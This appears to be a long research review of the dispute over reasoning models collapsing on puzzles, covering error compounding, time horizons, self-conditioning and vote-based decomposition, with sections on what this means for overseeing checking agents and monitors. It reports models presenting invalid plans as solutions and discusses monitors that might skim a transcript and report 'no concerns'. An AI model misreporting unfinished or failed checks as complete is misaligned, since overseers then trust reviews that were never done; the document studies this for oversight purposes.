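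Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that a boat for four "fundamentally changes the problem structure" and makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning, but they did not plainly say that the removed puzzles had been unsolvable. They also replied, correctly, that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs, in a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. So the impossible puzzles did not cause the failure, though they made it look more extensive than the data could support.

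The three-pair result may be stronger evidence than the team realised. Chan disputes their guess that such puzzles are scarce on the web. He found many published solutions for three pairs and a two-person boat, under the older names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". In his informal tests, the models seemed to do much better when he used those names, and sometimes they gave the correct answer after thinking that had failed to reach it. A change of names should not matter to a solver working from the rules, so these results suggest that the models were recalling a solution. Chan, who is otherwise dismissive of the paper, calls this the best case he can make for it.

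### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function that would print the moves, instead of listing the moves themselves. The function was to be in Lua, a small programming language. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had collapsed at eight disks in the Apple tests, as well as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 328,000 needed to list the moves. He gives no exact accuracy figure and says he could not afford many trials.

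The result is believable even with few trials, because the program is short and appears in many textbooks. A function for 15 disks is no harder to write than one for three, because the number of disks is just an input. Lawsen's test therefore confirms that the models knew the method, but it does not show that they could carry it out.

The two sides therefore disagree about what the test was for. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study how models reason, and a program the model has probably seen before would reveal little about that. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in a maths exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. They add that a model that cannot reliably take sequential steps by itself is unlikely to write complex code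 or coordinate several tools reliably. They think tools become interesting when there is no ready-made algorithm and the model has to work one out.

Chan, one of the critics, asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs. He says that he would almost certainly make a mistake if he wrote out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves, so he would write a script, as the models do. He is interested in intelligence that includes noticing when a program would do a job better. Goedecke adds that people who lack the patience for a thousand moves can still reason.

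Khan and colleagues use the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can work out and what a text-only test allows it to do. Of these critics, only they tried to measure it on a puzzle that requires search. With access to Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, an older model that does not produce thinking tokens, solved River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs. o4-mini had failed at five pairs without tools. The models usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that tries every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

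GPT-4o and o4-mini responded differently to a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which has too many positions to search exhaustively. GPT-4o made up a plausible rule for who should cross next, ran it in Python and presented the result as a solution without detecting that it was invalid. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that it broke the rules, and switched to a method that moves complete pairs, which it checked before answering.

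These few saved chat sessions cannot show how often either model behaves this way, but they give some support to each side. Tools removed a failure that the Apple team had treated as a limit on reasoning, but GPT-4o's answer supports the team's warning that a model can use a tool without knowing whether its plan makes sense. Khan and colleagues suggest testing every model twice, once without tools and once with a code interpreter and a place to store notes. That seems the sensible way to settle the argument, since the two tests measure different things and people need to know both.

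### Length as a measure of difficulty

Lawsen objects that the Apple team, by counting moves, confused the work of writing out a solution with the difficulty of finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that knows the standard method has only one move to consider at each step, however long the solution is. In Blocks World, the solution grows slowly as blocks are added, but the number of possible moves at each step grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. A specialised program can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

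Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World instructions required the shortest sequence of moves, while the scoring program accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder task than the one the team scored. The prompt in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest sequence.

Chan's explanation is that Claude succeeds at five-disk Hanoi but fails at three-pair River Crossing because only River Crossing requires a search. Checker Jumping also requires one. Its solutions are fairly short, but the obvious way to find them, guessing and checking, takes exponentially more steps as the puzzle gets larger.

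Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. In their own data, models solve more than half of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves but fail at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take a few dozen moves or fewer. But the researchers do not accept that search explains the gap, because the Tower of Hanoi has far more possible move sequences. This is a poor comparison, since a solver that knows the Hanoi method never has to search those sequences.

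Defenders of the tests have a better argument, which is that three-pair River Crossing is small enough to search. It involves six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^7 = 128 positions, and the rule about agents forbids many of them. A patient person could work through the rest on paper. The need to search makes the puzzle harder than its 11 crossings suggest, but it doesn't excuse a model's failure when the model has 64,000 tokens to search in.

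### A replication in smaller pieces

If the Hanoi failures came from the length of the answer, asking for a few moves at a time should prevent them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, at the Spanish National Research Council's robotics centre in Madrid, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reused the Apple prompts with small changes and ran ten trials at each puzzle size from three to ten disks. In each request, they gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves towards the goal, then started the next request from the resulting position.

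Success still fell as the puzzles grew, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently. No reply came near the output limit, so the limit cannot have caused these failures. The model also did not have to reconstruct the position from hundreds of earlier moves. As in the Apple tests, the thinking tokens per request rose with puzzle size and then dropped once the puzzles became too hard, even though each request was for the same small number of moves. This counts against the idea that models cut their effort only because a long answer lies ahead, although the prompt still showed how big the whole puzzle was.

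Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, but the experiment does not quite support this. Because one mistake ended a trial, a small chance of error in each of many requests could produce the same steep fall. Splitting the task also adds a difficulty, since a solver given a half-finished position must first work out which stage of the standard method it has reached, instead of following the method without a break from the start.

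They then had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves so far. This setup did worse, and the pair began to struggle at only four disks. They rarely broke a rule, but in most trials they moved back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal, and their token use stayed high throughout. This looks more like a failure of planning than of execution, and a simulator that checked only for illegal moves would have missed most of these failures.

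The results for River Crossing were quite different. The researchers used only solvable puzzles, with boats for two to four people and between two and 100 pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two. The Apple team's models had failed a three-pair puzzle with that boat size, so their failure may have been specific to those models. Gemini used the most tokens and had the lowest success rates on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and it did worst with five pairs.

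The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, the solver can keep moving complete pairs, so it never risks breaking the rule about agents. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all follow one pattern. Five pairs with a boat for three need only 11 crossings, but the solver has to split the pairs up and reunite them in the right order, with little room for error.

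A run of 197 correct crossings is evidence against any simple rule that models fail after a certain number of steps. But the study used only one model, and with ten trials, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The researchers also had to estimate the Apple results by eye from published charts, so their comparison shows only the broad pattern.

### What survives the objections

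The objections about unsolvable puzzles and about output limits for 13 disks or more are correct, and both concern data that the Apple team has since removed. The point about length also holds, and the replication strengthens it, because the hardest River Crossing puzzle had one of the shorter solutions.

It is less clear how many failures came from models declining to do the work. Chan's and Goedecke's observations make this a good explanation for Claude and R1 at nine or ten disks. The explanation has little direct support at seven and eight disks, and Gemini's failure on short requests suggests that there was also another cause.

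The critics also concentrated on two of the four puzzles. Chan says he had no time to examine the others but expected similar problems with them. Goedecke later added a note to his essay conceding that the best argument against it was its focus on the Tower of Hanoi, since models failed earlier on other puzzles that took far fewer steps. The clearest example is Checker Jumping, where models collapsed at four checkers of each colour. The whole solution takes 24 moves, or about 240 tokens at Lawsen's rate. The puzzle is solvable, and the answer is too short for the output limit to explain the failure or for tedium to explain much of it. The only explanation these critics have offered is that the puzzle requires a search.

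So the objections remove much of the evidence that every model fails once a task reaches a certain length. There is still good evidence that the early-2025 models were unreliable at some short tasks with strict rules, and that they could not carry out by hand a procedure they could write as a program.

### What this view implies for oversight

A company that accepts the critics' argument should test a checking agent with the tools it will have at work, because what the underlying model can write out without tools is a poor guide to how the agent will perform. The test should also show whether the agent checks its own plan. Suppose the agent that checks payment software for exposed card numbers writes a search script with a mistake in the pattern. The script runs without errors, as GPT-4o's did, but finds no matches, and the agent reports that the code is safe. Planting a few exposed numbers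 in the files beforehand would reveal the mistake.

This view is less reassuring about monitors, because tools help them only with the parts of the job a program can do, such as searching a transcript for a file name. Tools usually cannot settle whether an agent altered a test to fix it or to cheat, so the monitor has to read and reason by itself, as the models in the Apple tests did. Chan himself lists weaker performance on very long inputs and general unreliability among the better reasons to doubt language models. He says he has to check research that models do for him because they sometimes misreport sources.

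The most worrying part of the critics' case, for anyone who relies on monitors, is the idea that models stop early. Chan regards a model's declining to write out a thousand moves as good judgement, and for a puzzle it may be. But Claude then gave a wrong answer in the requested format. A monitor that did the same with a long transcript would read part of it and return "no concerns". Nobody in this dispute tested monitors, so whether they do this is an open question. A company could reduce the risk by letting the monitor answer "not fully checked", requiring it to list the steps it examined, and comparing some of those lists with the transcripts.

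The mistakes in the puzzle tests could recur in tests of monitors. If researchers plant a harmful action that leaves no trace in the transcript, a monitor will miss it because the task is impossible, as it was for models asked to take six pairs across a river in a boat for three. The miss rate would then reflect the flaw in the test more than the monitor's ability. And if difficulty depends on how tightly the rules constrain a task, a company cannot make monitoring safe just by keeping transcripts short. It would need to test short transcripts with subtle violations as well as long ones with obvious violations.

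## The view that small errors add up over long tasks

A third group of researchers accepts that the models failed at something real, but attributes the failure to execution. In their view, a model can have a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and still make mistakes while writing out the moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that the models in the Apple tests must have had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong.

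### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

S(n) = p^n.

To find the longest task it can complete at a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

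The horizon length, H, is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error. At 99% step accuracy, H is 69 steps, and the model has about an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves of eight-disk Hanoi. At 99.9%, H is 693 steps, and the chance of completing all 255 moves is about 77%. When step accuracy p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. On a test of single questions, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be less than one percentage point, which is why Sinha and colleagues think such tests give an illusion of slowing progress.

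| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% step accuracy | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size will solve about 81% at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move never changed. Progress looks just as abrupt, because raising a model's accuracy per move from 98% to 99.5% raises its success rate with eight disks from 0.6% to 28%.

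The formula doesn't fit all of Apple's results. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 45. If that is the median, its step accuracy was about 98.5%, and it should have solved about 2% of eight-disk puzzles, which is close to its actual rate. But at the same step accuracy, it would have solved only 62% of five-disk puzzles, and it solved almost all of them. It must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle.

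### A task with the plan supplied

The main experiment by Sinha and colleagues removes the need for planning by giving the model a sequence of words to process and a dictionary with all the knowledge the task needs. The dictionary, provided at the start, assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model has to look up its value, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the correct answer is −7.

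The team ran this on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with thinking turned off. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A run counted as failed after any wrong total, and by that measure even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn.

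The team also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right value to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell over time. Models made almost no errors looking up values or adding pairs of numbers when they had no total to maintain. The difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing the other work. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

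### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased.

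In self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text before it contains its own mistakes. One suggested explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Length alone had almost no effect on very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 over 100 turns, but they still self-conditioned.

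Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their thinking text did not refer back to those answers, and the system had deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so they may have treated each turn afresh. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. The team tested this in only one family of thinking models. Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less effective. Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of space in its context window, while the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

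Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows another way one mistake can last. He had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and write down the running count each time. Partway through, he raised one count in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but never fixed the error, so every count it reported from then on was wrong even though its step accuracy was fine. When he instead put the true count in front of every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

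These experiments altered only text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories that were not connected to a real environment. If a real agent deletes the wrong file, removing the mistake from its history does not bring the file back. Sinha and colleagues also examined other researchers' notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Because it relies on judgements of written notes, this evidence is much weaker than their controlled test.

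### How far models get in one response

The team also gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out its working, even DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps.

These are all 2025 models, and the 80% threshold is stricter than the 50% normally used for horizon length. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Gemini's to about 99.8%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy thus corresponds to an 18-fold difference in the length of the longest task. Since a model could in principle add a list in parallel, the team repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to parallelize. Thinking made a large difference in that test too.

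Newer models still do worse on at least some tasks as the number of steps grows. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code to simulate 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences.

### Half-lives and human working time

Few real tasks divide neatly into equal steps. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that the same arithmetic works with minutes of human labour in place of steps. He used data from METR, which had run agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long each task took people. In his model, an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it gives

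S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon.

The half-life model predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to reach a higher success rate. The 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the noise. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less.

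Ord changed his mind in February 2026. A reanalysis of the METR data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ stretches the curve, and k controls how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon completes 20% of four-hour tasks, instead of the 6% predicted by the half-life model, but reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about three seconds.

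METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve. According to Ord, this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. He concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these cannot be used to determine whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. By the one-hour mark it has failed at almost all of the harder tasks, so failures become rarer, even though its chance of failing in any given minute never changed within any task. Ord himself raised this possibility in 2025.

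Zhao's alternative is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, since both involve two hours in which the model could fail. If both attempts succeed more often than that, the hazard probably rises during the task. In METR's first data release, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard and ruled out one that was constant or falling throughout. The results from the second release were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, the results did not rule out a constant hazard for any of the ten leading models.

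The test makes assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that longer tasks are not systematically harder relative to their length. If they are, the hazard will seem to rise even when the agent is no more error-prone late in a task than early on. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Do errors really behave this way?

Repetitive laboratory tasks allow a cleaner test of the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked leading 2025 models to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The p^n rule failed in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short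 strings and then dropped faster than the rule predicts, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344. In the letter task, no letter depends on the one before it, so nothing in the task itself would make errors cluster.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit badly. They suggest that slight inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

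a = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

Suppose the noise formula and p^n both give 50% accuracy at some task length. At half that length, p^n gives 71% and the noise formula gives 94%. At twice the length, p^n gives 25% and the noise formula gives 16%. Under the noise formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

The idea that small errors add up fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including a version of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels. The prompt for that version gave a simple rule for finding the disk to move at each step, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. Li and colleagues used a similar account of accumulating noise to argue that reasoning has a limit, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

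Steps can also differ in difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and measured the error rate at every move. For the Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly. In Checker Jumping, models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few moves o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Average step accuracy is misleading when errors are concentrated like this. If a model gets 166 moves of a 168-move puzzle right 99.9% of the time and the other two only 40% of the time, its average step accuracy is 99.2%. The formula then gives a 25% chance of success, but the real chance is 14%.

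On longer and more varied tasks, agents sometimes do worse than p^n predicts and sometimes better. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes their decline as faster than the rule predicts. That was true of Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the rule gives 33%. But average success across the ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5%, compared with the 34% that the rule gives for that average.

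One reason may be that agents can correct themselves, which the formula rules out. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76% of later errors of the same type. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps has a horizon of 69 steps, but correcting 57% of those errors would raise it to about 160.

Failed runs look much worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 of them. In 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and made a new plan, but none of their responses fully removed the original error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover overall. The results do suggest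 that noticing an error is often not enough to correct it.

### River Crossing and the fall in thinking

Compounding errors are consistent with the finding that supplying the Hanoi algorithm made no difference, but they explain the River Crossing results less well. A model that succeeds less than 5% of the time on 11 crossings must have a step accuracy below about 76%, which means it gets about a quarter of its moves wrong, too many to be occasional slips. Solving five-disk Hanoi 95% of the time requires a step accuracy above 99.8%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the p^n model to the Apple puzzles and ranks the Tower of Hanoi as the hardest because its solutions grow fastest. A model that made errors on 5% of its moves would complete 11 crossings 57% of the time and 31 Hanoi moves only 20% of the time, but Claude did far better on the Hanoi puzzle.

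Any extra difficulty in making a crossing rather than a Hanoi move lies mostly in planning, so it does little to defend the view that small errors add up. The running-sum experiment gave the model a plan, so it cannot show that execution errors caused failures on a puzzle where the model had to find one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that short-sighted planning causes many long-task failures. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links between facts, choosing whichever link looked best at each step. It often made a bad first choice and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, this method did as well as one that looked ahead. The result shows how a task can fail at the first step while every later step looks sensible. It doesn't show that reasoning models plan this way, because the researchers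 built the short-sightedness into the method.

The fall in thinking tokens is also hard to explain on this view. Even if its errors compound, a model should still write more for a longer puzzle. Supporters could add that models give up on tedious work, or that large puzzles look unfamiliar to them, but then errors in execution would be only part of the explanation.

### What this view implies for oversight

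On this view, whether to trust a model with a long task depends on how often it has to succeed. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without error, but it can take only ten steps if it needs a 99% chance. A checking agent that takes 20,000 steps to review a large codebase would need an error rate of about one in 190,000 steps to have a 90% chance of making no errors. A company that knows only the agent's 50% horizon still needs to know its horizon at the success rate the task requires, and the dispute over the METR curves shows that estimating the second from the first is unreliable.

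Few reviews have to be flawless, though. Opening the same file twice wastes a little time, but marking an unread file as checked may hide a flaw permanently. The company can therefore focus its own checks on mistakes that the agent is unlikely to notice or cannot undo. Catching and repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, which would extend a 69-step horizon to about 690 steps.

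Another model may be better placed than the agent to catch the agent's errors. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the 95 failed runs. This is an estimate, because they did not rerun the agents with a reviewer. They also judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

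Self-conditioning is a reason to split a long review into separate sessions, particularly for models that do not think before each step. An ordinary program could keep the list of checked files and give it to the agent at the start of each session, much as Serval supplied the correct count. The program should add a file only after confirming that the agent opened it, because a false entry would carry over into every later session.

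Transcript length affects a monitor's misses and false alarms differently. Suppose a monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. It would flag 63% of harmless transcripts with 1,000 steps. But if a harmful action leaves traces in three steps and the monitor has a 60% chance of noticing each, it catches the action 94% of the time. If the action appears in only one step, that chance stays at 60%, however long the transcript is. Real monitors can take the whole transcript into account, and their errors are unlikely to be independent, so a company would have to measure its monitor's miss and false alarm rates at the lengths it uses.

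## Whether newer models, tools and decomposition move the failure point

The three views lead to different expectations about where models will fail next. If Shojaee and colleagues found a limit built into reasoning models, newer models should still run into it, perhaps at slightly larger problem sizes. If the test conditions caused the failures, tools should remove most of them. If small errors add up, making single steps more reliable should move the failure point much later. A company could do little about a fixed limit except keep reviews short, but if the limit can move, spending more on each step could make longer reviews possible.

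### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. Two of the models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from the second half of 2025. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to the others.

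So collapse did not disappear with the models of early 2025. Whether these models hit the same limit is harder to say. Utsho and colleagues place the threshold at the size λ where accuracy falls most steeply:

λ* = argmax |dAcc/dλ|.

Every falling curve has a steepest point, so this definition gives a threshold even for a model that makes rare, random errors. They also argue that a model following a real algorithm should decline gradually, and that an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. But their account of the Tower of Hanoi includes the p^n rule, under which a constant error rate produces a steep fall. An experiment by Raju and Netrapalli also casts doubt on the argument. They gave models detailed instructions for choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, along the curve that their formula for accumulating errors predicts.

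The failure point moved further in Checker Jumping. The models in the Apple tests collapsed at around four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. When Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves. GPT-5.2 had trouble with 15 (255 moves). The model, the strategy and the division into single moves all differ from the Apple tests, so we can't credit the improvement to newer models alone. Pushkin and Abbé also ran both models at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have let them solve larger puzzles.

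GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in these puzzle studies. Its results don't show where GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out almost a year later, would fail. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on 13-step sequences in *ExeWorldBench*, a test in which the model writes code instead of listing moves.

### A million moves, one at a time

In November 2025 a team mostly from Cognizant AI Lab solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, all 1,048,575 moves of it, without a single error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe the system, which they call MAKER. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not produce thinking tokens. For each move, the system works like this:

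1. A program sends the model the rules, a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the reply if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. The program collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It then puts the winning position into a fresh call for the next move. That call contains none of the earlier working.

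The strategy reduces each move to a very small decision. Under one standard rule for an even number of disks, the model moves the smallest disk one peg along on every other turn. In between, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. To follow this rule, it needs only the current position and which disk moved last.

The program discards overlong and badly formatted replies because they are more likely to be wrong, though some contain the right move. The team found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and that the long replies often repeated the same reasoning. Bad formatting was also a sign of bad reasoning. An earlier version of the program tried to repair badly formatted replies, which hid this sign and left more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

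The error rate per move stayed about the same as the team added disks. In the Apple tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with ten, although both puzzles begin with the same moves. Together, the results suggest that puzzle size alone does little harm when a model sees only the current position. They fit the view that a model becomes less reliable as its own text gets longer, though the two teams used different models and prompts.

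### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and that all its wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. Meyerson and colleagues use a standard result about gambling games to find the chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes. For a task with s moves, the chance that it wins every vote is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

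The power of k arises because every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by three has a counterpart, with right and wrong swapped, in which the right answer wins by three. At 99% accuracy, a right vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one. The counterpart has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones than the original, so it is 99³, or about 970,000, times as likely. The wrong answer therefore wins about once in 970,000 moves. Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives slightly more than one expected error and a 34% chance of none.

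| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result per move, at 99% accuracy | Success over 20 disks at 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | over 99.99% |

The required lead rises with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move. This assumes that errors are independent. To test that, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

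Sinha and colleagues found little gain from voting on whole answers, and the same arithmetic suggests why. At 99% accuracy per move, about one in 29,000 complete solutions to ten-disk Hanoi would be correct. Getting the correct solution three times would take about 88,000 attempts, each over 1,000 moves long. Voting on each move separately would take about 3,100 short calls, because almost every vote ends after three replies. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

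The MAKER team wrote the strategy into the prompt, decided what counted as a step, and used a program to pass the position from one step to the next. They also knew the correct answer to every move, which let them measure the model's accuracy and choose the required voting lead before the full run. They wanted to test execution separately from the ability to work out a strategy. MAKER shows that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable process. It doesn't address the complaint that models cannot plan, and anyone who objected to tools in the Apple tests could also object to MAKER's program, although that program never chose a move.

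An agent checking a company's payment software could work in a similar way, with one call per file and several votes on each. That should help catch mistakes visible within a single file. It would not catch a leak in which one file passes a card number to another that logs it, because each file looks harmless alone. Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in small steps, since a model with a narrow task and little information is easier to confine and audit. That is plausible, but somebody still has to judge whether the steps are harmful in combination.

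### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. If a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the formula above gives the right move a 23% chance of winning. Raising the required lead to ten cuts that chance to 2%, so taking more votes makes the result worse.

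This happens on the few hard moves that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping, which o4-mini encountered in puzzles with 12 or more checkers of each colour. On the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks, which is why voting worked well there. Using a separate call for each move also made mistakes permanent, because the model had no record of how it had reached a position and could not go back to an earlier one. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

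Their remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model may notice this and revise its answer. The program asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before it. The program discards any sequence that conflicts with the move already made, counts each remaining sequence as a vote for the current move, and continues until one candidate leads by three. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, or 195 moves, two sizes larger than it could solve with single-move calls.

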